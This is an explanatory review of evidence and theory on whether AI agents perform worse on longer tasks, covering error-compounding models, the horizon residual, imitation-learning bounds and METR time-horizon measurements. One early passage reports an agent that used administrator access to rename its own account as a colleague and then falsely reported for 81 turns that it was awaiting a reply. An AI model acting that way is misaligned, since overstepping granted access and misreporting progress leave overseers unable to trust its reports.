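# Do AI agents get worse as tasks get longer? Compounding errors, drift and the evidence on long-horizon performance

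## What "longer" means, and what the two hypotheses claim

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It reads its instructions and what has happened so far, picks an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and repeats until it ends the task or hits a limit. People now give agents tasks that run for hours or days, and researchers disagree about how the added length affects performance. Some expect agents to drift from their goals and compound their errors as the work goes on. Others expect an agent that has mastered one kind of task to handle longer versions of it with little extra risk, because it can notice and fix its mistakes. The answer affects how often people should check an agent's work.

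### Agents, stages and runs

The scaffold, sometimes called the harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, its memory and the loop itself. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model finishes longer tasks with a better scaffold. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

A step is one action, or one turn of the loop. A stage is a part of the task with its own test of success, such as "the bug no longer appears". It may take one step or several hundred. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including everything the agent did and saw. The context is the text the model can see at a given moment, and the model's context window limits its length.

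A run can grow to many times the size of the context window, and the scaffold then has to drop or summarise older material. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, and the system's ability to keep information between steps or sessions. Unchecked errors accumulate over a long run, as *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes, and summarising hides the evidence of them.

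It can be hard to say what "long" means for an agent's run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the agent changed its environment only twice, when it renamed the account and when it messaged the wrong person.

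### What makes a task long

The number of steps an agent takes is the easiest measure of length to count, but often the most misleading. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps failing can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. The failures then cause the length, so longer runs will fail more often even if length does no harm. To avoid this problem, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it. They count eight actions for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, and that number stays the same however many actions a particular agent takes, so an agent that fails such a task after 50 actions has still failed at a short task.

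Tasks with many parts can differ in how those parts connect. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hundred independent renames in a body of code with a migration in which the agent changes a database's schema, then the storage code, then the interface other programs use, then the client program. The paper proposes counting separately the number of stages and the depth of dependence, which is the number of stages on the longest chain in which each needs the one before. The renames have a hundred stages and a depth of one, while the migration has four stages and a depth of four. If the agent gets the seventeenth rename wrong, the other ninety-nine can still be right, whereas a bad schema can ruin everything built on it. Counting steps would not reveal this difference, since a single command can alter hundreds of files. Even independent renames become linked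 in practice if the agent does them all in one context, where each can affect the next.

The amount of history a model can see is another separate quantity. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave models the same sequences of operations in three layouts: one operation per turn with the full history visible, one per turn with a shortened history, and all the operations in a single prompt. Shortening the history made success fall faster as the number of operations grew. Each doubling of that number lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69, compared with 0.44 with the full history. The study has one author, its tasks are synthetic, and its models are small or old by 2026 standards (including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku), so the figures may not carry over to current agents. But the design shows that a tester can keep the work the same and change only what the model sees of its history.

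Finally, one can measure a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses this measure to define an agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in number of stages and depth of dependence. Longer tasks also tend to involve different kinds of work. According to *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post by a researcher at METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, the long tasks METR selects do not split trivially into short ones, so ten short mathematics problems do not count as one long problem.

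### The two hypotheses

Success usually falls as tasks get longer, and neither side needs to deny it. The dispute is about what lies behind the fall.

The degradation hypothesis is that an agent's work gets worse as a run goes on. It predicts that an agent will complete a stage of fixed difficulty less often late in a run than from a clean start. Chen and colleagues list the symptoms people have in mind. An agent may forget what it decided earlier, report that a job is complete when much of it remains, or gradually start working towards something else. The hypothesis would lose support if agents completed late stages as often within a run as from a clean start, or if clearing the accumulated history made no difference.

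Writers often combine this claim with a separate one. Wang, Bai and colleagues warn that even a small error rate per step compounds, so an agent that is reliable on short tasks almost always fails on long ones. That may well be true, but an agent with a constant error rate is as good at its last step as at its first.

The distinction affects how to interpret Mittal's argument that every agent must eventually collapse. In one experiment, an agent had to follow a hidden chain from link to link. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, and none succeeded in more than a third of attempts with sixteen. Across the study's tasks, a curve with constant reliability per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Taken alone, this result points to compounding. The degradation hypothesis has better support from average accuracy per step, which fell from 0.58 in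 the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But that fall doesn't necessarily mean the models got worse at individual steps. In one task, the model applies a series of edits to a string of text, and a single early slip makes every later answer wrong, however well the model carries out the later edits.

The threshold hypothesis is that capability at a kind of task determines success, and that length adds little difficulty once an agent has mastered that kind. An early discussion, *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, sets out both sides. Longer tasks look harder because errors accumulate, but they can also be easier because they leave more room for control and correction. A chess grandmaster may lose a game at extreme speed but win the same game with time to think. A manager who notices a bad hire can hire someone else, and so can build a good team without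 judging every candidate correctly. The discussion adds that playing a thousand games of noughts and crosses in a row should not be much harder than playing one.

These examples support claims of different strength, and evidence can refute one while leaving another standing:

- The weak version holds that long tasks go no worse than the agent's record on their stages predicts.
- The middle version holds that long tasks go better than predicted, for example because the agent can return to an early mistake when a later test exposes it.
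- The strong version holds that the agent's work improves as the run proceeds, for example because it comes to know the code it is working on.

The noughts and crosses example fits the weak version, and the manager who corrects a bad hire fits the middle version. Neither example shows that the work itself improves over time.

The weak version is a more modest claim than it may seem. An agent that completes each of a hundred independent renames 99% of the time will get all of them right in only 37% of attempts, exactly as its record on single renames predicts. At 99.9%, the figure is 90%. So "length adds little" holds only if mastery means a success rate very close to one on each stage, or if the agent can repair its mistakes.

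### Three sources of decline

A falling success rate can have several origins, and Peng and colleagues separate three, each with its own control.

The simplest explanation is that a longer task offers more chances to fail. The stages are no harder, but more of them must succeed. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* describes the simplest model of this, in which each step has the same independent chance of ending the attempt. To control for this effect, researchers can measure the agent on each stage separately and combine the results to predict its performance on the whole task.

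Longer tasks may also contain harder work. A ten-minute job often has a clear specification and a quick test, while a week-long project is more likely to include ambiguous, specialised or poorly checked parts. To control for this, the tester has to match the stages of the short and long tasks for difficulty, measured by how often the agent being tested succeeds at them. A person's label of "easy" or "hard" is inadequate, because the same change to a program may be easy when a failing test points to the fault and hard when no feedback arrives until the end.

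The remaining source is history dependence, in which earlier parts of the run make later steps harder. The history includes the text in the context, the files the agent has changed and the errors it has left in them. A model may err more often because its context contains its own earlier errors, an effect known as self-conditioning. Coding agents can also be hampered by files that their earlier changes broke, even when the context is free of errors. To test for history dependence, researchers can run the same work with the history kept, cleared, compressed or repaired, and compare the results. Only history dependence counts as degradation under the hypothesis, though history can also help, because an agent that has become familiar with a project may find later stages easier.

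The explanations in *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* mostly fit this scheme. Two concern harder work, because longer tasks call for more judgement and more specialised knowledge. A third, random failure at each step, is a case of compounding, and a fourth, self-conditioning, is a form of history dependence. The fifth is that long tasks require an agent to plan its time and abandon approaches that are not working, which models do poorly. It is harder to place because an agent needs this skill only when it manages the whole task, so no single stage tests it.

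### The product baseline and the horizon residual

To find out whether a long run adds anything beyond its parts, Peng and colleagues propose a comparison. The tester divides the task into stages and fixes a checkpoint for each, a starting state in which the earlier stages are already complete. The tester then starts the agent from each checkpoint many times and records its success rate there, written q₁ for stage one, q₂ for stage two, and so on. Multiplying these rates gives the product baseline:

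P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The same agent, with the same model, scaffold and tools, then attempts the whole task from beginning to end, and its success rate is P(observed). The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

horizon residual = ln( P(expected) / P(observed) )

Suppose a coding agent must make four independent repairs, and it completes each one 80% of the time when working on it alone. The product baseline is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completes all four in 41% of full runs, the residual is zero, and compounding accounts for the whole decline from 80%. If it completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as the baseline predicts.

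The stage rates already reflect how hard each stage is, so the baseline accounts for both compounding and harder local work, provided the measured stages match those of the full task. The residual includes the effects of history dependence and anything else that differs between the full run and the checkpoint tests. For a given agent and set of tasks, the residual's sign bears on the hypotheses as follows.

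| Horizon residual | Degradation hypothesis | Threshold hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Fits, but other causes can produce the same result | Counts against all three versions |
| About zero | Counts against a net decline | Fits the weak version; counts against the middle and strong versions |
| Negative | Counts against a net decline | Fits the weak and middle versions; the strong version needs evidence stage by stage |

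The last cell requires breaking the residual down by stage. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the agent's success rates at each stage of full runs, counting only runs that passed the earlier stages. The residual is then the sum of ln(q/r) over the stages. The agent has no history at stage one, so under matched conditions q₁ and r₁ should be equal and the first term should be zero. The degradation hypothesis implies that later terms rise above zero. The strong threshold hypothesis implies that they fall further and further below zero, which would also make the total negative. The middle version requires only a negative total, which could result from one well-timed correction.

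Peng and colleagues illustrate the sum with terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs, which correspond to success rates of about 65%, 49%, 44% and 72% in full runs. The shortfall is largest at the third repair, but damage done earlier may have surfaced only there. No work has accumulated before the first repair, so its 0.2 probably reflects chance or some difference between the two kinds of test.

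Because there are many such differences, the residual does not identify a cause. A checkpoint for "fix the fault in this file" includes the location, while in the full task the agent may have to find the file itself. Four separate tests may allow more total time and more retries than one long run. An agent may budget its effort badly across the whole task while handling each part well. Any of these yields a positive residual even if the agent's work doesn't get worse. A residual of zero can also mislead, because damage from a cluttered history and gains from error correction may cancel out. To test a suspected cause, the experimenter has to change only that cause, for example by clearing the context at intervals, and then measure both the prediction and the outcome again.

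The product baseline also assumes a fixed path on which the agent must pass every stage. If the agent can take several routes or retry a failed stage, the tester must simulate how it moves between states. An agent may also complete stage one in a valid way that does not fit the checkpoint prepared for stage two.

Small samples also make the result uncertain. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 full runs, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives the 1.41 a standard error of about 0.45. Roughly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the full runs, of which only five succeeded. The residual would probably still be positive, but it could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.3. When the baseline is near zero, as it will be for a long task with mediocre stage rates, we can learn almost nothing from the comparison. Grading errors add more uncertainty. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which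 judges disagreed with purpose-written tests on 1.4% of runs and with tests inherited from existing code changes on 32.4%, enough to hide a small residual.

*Benchmarking the Residual* is a position paper and reports no residual from real data. None of the studies it reviews carried out all four steps of its procedure: measuring matched stages, composing a prediction, observing full runs and then intervening on a suspected cause. The paper says its proposal would be much weaker if different reasonable choices of checkpoint gave residuals of opposite sign on the same tasks, or if the residual revealed no more than a plain comparison between runs with and without a reset.

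## Theory: when errors compound and when they do not

If an agent has the same success rate on every stage of a task, the product baseline is that rate raised to the power of the number of stages. Writers have used this formula to argue both that long tasks are hopeless for language models and that small improvements will soon make them routine. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory predicts the reliability of long runs. The existing simple models disagree mostly because they assume different things about what happens after an error.

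### Constant, independent errors

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and that one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

P(success) = pⁿ

To find the longest task an agent completes at a chosen rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an agent with 99% accuracy per step and a 50% chance of finishing the task, this gives 0.693/0.01005, or 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it gives 693. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so cutting errors tenfold makes the horizon ten times longer. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon sharply. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per step can handle tasks of only ten steps if it must finish 99% of them. In this model, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, which researchers can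 check against real agents.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue for optimism about long tasks. Doubling the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success, from one to two, four and then eight, requires accuracy per step to rise from 50% to 71%, 84% and 92%. These gains get smaller each time, so a benchmark of short tasks would show progress slowing down while the length of feasible tasks kept doubling. The paper adopts the formula's assumptions only for illustration, and in its experiments accuracy per step does not stay constant.

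### The argument that language models must diverge

Autoregressive language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the ones before it. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who was then also at Meta, has argued that these models are doomed. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of slides for a lecture at Harvard, defines e as the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concluded that the process "diverges exponentially" and is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

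LeCun acknowledged in an interview that the independence of errors is "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman asked whether the many true statements in the training data might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun said no. Developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, he said, but training covers only a tiny part of all possible prompts. This is a reason to expect some errors on unusual prompts, but it doesn't show that errors are equally likely at every token or that later text cannot correct them.

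Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions about errors: their probability is constant, they are independent, and the model never recovers from one.

Independence matters less than the other two. Let eₜ be the chance of leaving the set of correct answers at token t, given that the text has not left it yet. The probability of a correct answer is exactly the product of all the (1 − eₜ), however the errors depend on each other. LeCun's argument for exponential decay requires eₜ to stay above some fixed positive level as the text grows. His definition of e also makes every error final, because no continuation can rescue a text that has left the set of correct answers. But a proof that contains a wrong line, a remark that the line is wrong, and then the right line may still count as a correct proof, in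 which case the wrong line was not an error in LeCun's sense. The dispute is therefore about how often a model makes errors that it cannot correct later.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that eₜ is close to zero for most tokens. They cite studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while grammar and the nearby words largely settle the rest. If k of the n tokens are "key" tokens of this kind, with their own error rate, then

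P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

How accuracy declines with length depends on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with the total number of tokens, n. Suppose that key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and the others never do. If k grows as the square root of n, a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens and is correct 37% of the time. If k stops growing at some point, adding more tokens after that doesn't make the text less likely to be correct.

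The evidence that k grows this slowly is thin. About 9% of tokens were found to be key, and if that share is the same at every length, k grows in proportion to n. The chance of success then declines exponentially again, reaching 50% at about 770 tokens instead of 69. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other work and acknowledge that no one has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. For an agent, how k grows probably depends on the task. In a task made up of independent renames, for example, the number of decisions grows in proportion to the number of renames.

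How the parts of an output depend on each other may also matter. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives an upper bound on accumulated error for outputs in which tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, and a lower bound for outputs with many long-range dependencies. Majumdar gives code as an example of mainly local dependence. That may be true within a function, but not across a chain of dependent changes such as a database migration.

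Another objection, raised by a participant in the forum discussion of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, is that a text can drift away from the training distribution and still be coherent and true. The joint probability of a sequence shrinks as the sequence gets longer, almost regardless of its quality, so a low probability is not in itself a sign of error.

### When the agent can repair its errors

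An agent has more chances to recover from an error than a model writing a single answer, because it sees the results of its actions. If a test fails or a page does not load, the agent can go back. Miranda proposes an alternative to the constant-error model in which the system is either on track or off track, and has some chance of getting back on track at each step. Miranda reports no data, but the behaviour of such a process is easy to work out.

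Let a be the chance of a slip at each step while the agent is on track, and r the chance of a repair at each step while it is off track. In the long run, departures and returns must balance:

(share of time on track) × a = (share of time off track) × r

The on-track share is therefore r/(a + r). With a slip rate (a) of 1% per step and a repair rate (r) of 20%, it is 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. If an agent starts on track, its chance of being on track falls to this level within about twenty steps and stays there however long the task is. Over 1,000 steps, the agent slips nine or ten times on average and almost never avoids slipping altogether, but it still has a 95% chance of being on track at the end. If it could not repair slips, that chance would be 0.004%.

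The on-track share depends heavily on the repair rate. If the agent has only a 5% chance of repairing an error at each step, the share falls to 83%, and at 1% it falls to half. An agent that never notices its errors never repairs them, so its chance of still being on track after n steps is again pⁿ.

Some errors cannot be repaired, such as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file or adopts a false belief that it never has reason to check. Suppose that 5% of slips are irreversible and the rest can be repaired as before. Each step taken while on track then has a 0.05% chance of causing permanent failure. The probability of being on track falls to 50% after about 1,350 steps, and the probability of having avoided an irreversible slip falls to 50% after about 1,450. Both figures are roughly twenty times the 69 steps in the model without repair, because only one slip in twenty is irreversible.

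So the exponential decline returns, but much more slowly, and its rate depends almost entirely on irreversible errors. Doubling the repair rate from 20% to 40% adds fewer than 20 steps to the horizon, while halving the share of slips that are irreversible roughly doubles the horizon. LeCun's conclusion holds for any system with a steady rate of irreversible errors, but the formula is not evidence that this rate is high enough to matter for a task of a given length.

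The two-state model is optimistic in treating an old error as no harder to fix than a new one. An agent that builds three stages of a migration on a bad schema has more to undo than one that notices the problem at once. If errors get harder to fix over time, early detection is worth more than the model implies. In a related result for text, Majumdar shows that accumulated error falls when a perfect verifier checks and corrects the output at intervals.

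### When tasks differ in difficulty

Success can also fall more slowly than pⁿ without any repair, because some tasks are easier than others. If an agent gets every step right on half the tasks in a benchmark and 98% of steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is 99%. With 100 steps per task, it completes all of the first half and 13% of the second, or 57% overall, compared with 37% if its accuracy per step were 99% on every task.

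The hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, also appears to improve. At the first step it is 1% across the benchmark. By step 100, most runs on the harder tasks have failed, and only about 12% of the surviving runs are on those tasks. The hazard has therefore fallen by about three-quarters, to about 0.23%, although no run became more reliable. So a falling hazard in pooled results doesn't support the strong threshold hypothesis, in which the agent's work gets better as a run proceeds. It could even hide some degradation within runs.

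This happens only if the differences are between runs. If every run had fifty steps with a 100% chance of success and fifty with a 98% chance, the success rate for whole runs would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%, slightly below the 36.6% for a uniform 99%. Similarly, in the model of Arbuzov and colleagues, unequal error rates within a text do not slow the decline by themselves. The slower decline comes entirely from the assumption that key tokens become rarer as texts get longer.

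The same effect can distort the horizon residual. If a tester averages stage success rates over the whole benchmark and then multiplies them, the baseline is 37%, the actual success rate is 57%, and the residual is −0.44, which would look like evidence for error correction. The tester can avoid this by computing the baseline for each task and then averaging.

The table compares the probability of success in the four cases, all of which start with an average slip rate of 1% per step. In the cases with repair, success means being on track at the last step.

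| Steps | Uniform 99%, no repair | 20% repair, all slips reversible | 20% repair, 5% of slips irreversible | Half the tasks at 100%, half at 98%, no repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 91% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 59% | 50% |
| 10,000 | Near zero | 95% | 0.8% | 50% |

At ten steps the four cases are within about five percentage points of each other, so it is hard to distinguish them with short tests. Even long tests may not distinguish repair from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because both produce a curve that levels off.

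### When errors are correlated

It seems natural that correlated errors should make long tasks harder, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, turn this intuition into a formula. They assume an error rate of ε at each of T steps and a covariance of ρε² between the errors at any two steps, and conclude that

P(all steps succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

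If this were right, positive correlation would make success fall faster than pⁿ.

The formula fails when errors are perfectly correlated. An agent that fails at every step in 1% of runs and at no step in the other 99% has a 1% error rate at each step, and it completes 99% of tasks of any length. If its errors were independent, it would complete 37% of 100-step tasks. The covariance here corresponds to ρ = 99, and for that value the formula gives a success rate at 100 steps of less than one in a billion billion.

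Khanal and colleagues correctly show that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps. But the average number of failures stays the same, so when failures bunch together in some runs, more runs have none. For example, with two steps that each fail with probability ε, the probability that both succeed is (1 − ε)² plus the covariance of the failures, which is higher when the covariance is positive.

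With more than two steps, the correlations between pairs do not fully determine the success rate, but the usual ways errors cluster also raise the chance of a run without errors. Suppose an error is followed by another error half the time and the average error rate is still 1%. Errors after a success must then be rarer, at about 0.5%, and the agent gets through 100 steps without an error 60% of the time. In the benchmark of easy and hard tasks, an error shows that the task is hard, so further errors in that run are more likely, and the success rate is 57% instead of 37%.

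Khanal and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate alone. But if a task requires every step to be right, spreading the same number of errors more evenly would make the agent fail more often.

The study's results, from ten openly available models on 396 tasks, also do not show a decline faster than exponential. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. With a constant hazard per minute of human working time, 76.3% success on the short tasks would imply less than 1% on the long ones. This comparison is rough because human minutes are a poor proxy for an agent's steps, but a mixture of tasks and models would produce a decline this slow.

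The intuition about the confused agent does hold if the agent can recover. An agent that stays confused has a low repair rate, which in the two-state model reduces its chance of finishing on track.

### When one error makes the next more likely

Unlike correlation alone, self-conditioning adds errors to the total, because an error in the context raises the later error rate. Sinha and colleagues found such an effect in experiments that altered a model's record of its own past answers. Results on arithmetic also hint at it. The last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the numbers involved, so a wrong digit earlier in the answer gives no mathematical reason to get the last one wrong. Yet models predict the last digit better when given the correct earlier digits than when they generate the whole answer. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy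 Arithmetic* (2024) finds LeCun's argument "not fully satisfying" as an explanation, and suggests that a model may detect an error in its own output and then continue making errors.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for the effect. If the error rate with a clean history is q, and each earlier error adds c to it, the average error rate at step t is

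qₜ ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

The paper does not fit q or c to data, and its formula fails once the predicted error rate reaches 100%. The formula still helps show when self-conditioning matters. With q = 1% and c = 2%, the average error rate rises to about 7% by step 100, and a 100-step run contains about three errors on average instead of one. But a run without errors has none in its context to trigger the effect, so its error rate stays at 1%, and the chance of an error-free run is still 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

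If the first error ruins the task, self-conditioning therefore makes failed runs worse without causing any additional failures. A tester could easily underestimate the success rate of whole runs by multiplying the average success rates at each step, which fall from 99% at the start to 93% at the end. This predicts that only 4% of runs succeed, which is too low because the averages include steps taken after a run had already failed.

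Self-conditioning can make performance decline even when errors are repairable. Suppose that ten slips, all repaired, leave enough bad text in the context to raise the slip rate from 1% to 5%. The on-track share in the two-state model then drops from 95% to 80%, and irreversible slips occur about four times as often. Further slips would raise the rate again, so performance would keep falling instead of staying at a plateau. This would be degradation in the full sense, and clearing the context could reverse some of it.

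Degradation from context length is different because it affects even runs with no earlier errors. If the error rate in such a run rose steadily from 1% to 3% over 100 steps, the chance of completing all of them without an error would be about 13%, compared with 37% if the rate stayed at 1%.

### Results from imitation learning

Robotics researchers encountered compounding errors well before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the system to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert faced. Once the system makes a mistake, it may end up in situations that no demonstration covered.

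*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell. If a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each step costs at most one, then over T steps its expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a longer run offers more chances for a first mistake and also leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil.

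The bound describes the worst case, but on some problems mistakes do grow quadratically. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the learner predicts a sequence where each item depends on the one before. Their formula describes a process in which one error inverts all later answers until a second error inverts them back. With an error rate of 0.1%, the learner makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, whereas independent errors would give 0.1 and 0.2. The chance of a flawless run is the same in both cases, so the quadratic growth comes entirely from what happens after the first error, as in self-conditioning.

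Ross and colleagues propose an interactive remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, and the expert says which action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached. The learner then retrains with these examples added to its data, and the cycle repeats, so the learner sees how to continue from its own mistakes. The extra loss is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a wrong action can spoil the rest of the run, u can be as large as T and the bound again grows with T². Like repair in the two-state model, DAgger helps only to the extent that the environment allows recovery.

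Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the old bound suggests. They train the learner with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models use the same loss when they learn to predict text. They analyse entire runs instead of single steps. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run is at most of the order of log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent. The length of the run does not appear in this bound. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, a departure can reduce it by at most R, so the expected shortfall is at most of the order of R log|Π|/n.

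The bounds on the shortfall depend on whether the total reward has a fixed limit or grows with the number of steps, H, and on whether the learner shares parameters across steps. Parameter sharing means the learner uses the same policy at every step, so it can apply what it learns at one step to all the others. Leaving out the factor for the number of policies and demonstrations, the bounds grow as follows.

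| | Same policy at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R | H × R |
| Reward at every step, total up to H | H | H² |

A task that an agent either completes or fails has a total reward of at most one, and a language model uses the same parameters at every step. Such agents therefore belong in the top left cell, where the bound does not depend on the horizon. This holds even if the agent never recovers from a mistake, because the bound already allows a single departure from the demonstrated behavior to lose the entire reward. In terms of pⁿ, the learner's accuracy per step, p, must improve as the demonstrations get longer. It can do so because a longer demonstration also gives a shared policy more examples to learn from.

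Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training imitators for different horizons on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The shortfall did not grow with the horizon, and in the game it shrank slightly. In simplified text-generation experiments it depended little on length, though they describe those results as more nuanced. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot in general improve on this kind of behaviour cloning, but they expect interaction to help in practice, for example by letting the learner explore.

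The guarantee holds only if the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Even then, quadratic growth can return when the expert's choices are partly random and rewards come at every step. The most important limit for agents is that the demonstrations must be as long as the runs on which the learner is judged. A model trained on hour-long demonstrations has no such guarantee when it works for a week, because late in the run it may reach situations that its training never covered.

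## Evidence from tasks timed on humans

Most public debate about how long AI agents can work is based on measurements by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and measures how the agents' success varies with the time people needed. The tasks take people between one second and thirty hours. That range is wide enough to show whether success falls exponentially with task length, as it would if agents made independent errors at a constant rate and could not recover from them. But the long and short tasks are different tasks, so it is hard to tell how an agent's performance changes during a run.

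### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* has 170 tasks, all scored automatically. Sixty-six are single actions that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, mostly software tasks, take between one minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are research-engineering problems that take eight hours each. In one task of just under an hour, the agent must write a program that converts data files to a new format, working out the conversion from examples. In an eight-hour task, it must make a trading simulation run 30 times faster.

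METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience, who made more than 800 attempts and worked 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. This excludes failed attempts, although nearly half of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks failed. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time themselves.

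Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. Each time t doubles, the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) rise by a factor of e^β. The average β on this suite is about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that β, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

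A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go. The human time also depends on who does the task. When METR gave outside contractors some repairs to its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict, so a "two-hour task" is two hours of work for a capable newcomer.

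### The latest horizons and their limits

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the following values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model and release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
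| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

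If errors occurred independently at a constant rate and could not be corrected, every ratio would be 3.1. All six are higher, so the fitted curves fall more gradually than pⁿ. This evidence is limited because METR reads both horizons off the same logistic curve and does not measure the 80% horizon separately.

The intervals are wide mainly because the suite has few very long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Only five tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure for Mythos Preview is best read as "at least 16 hours".

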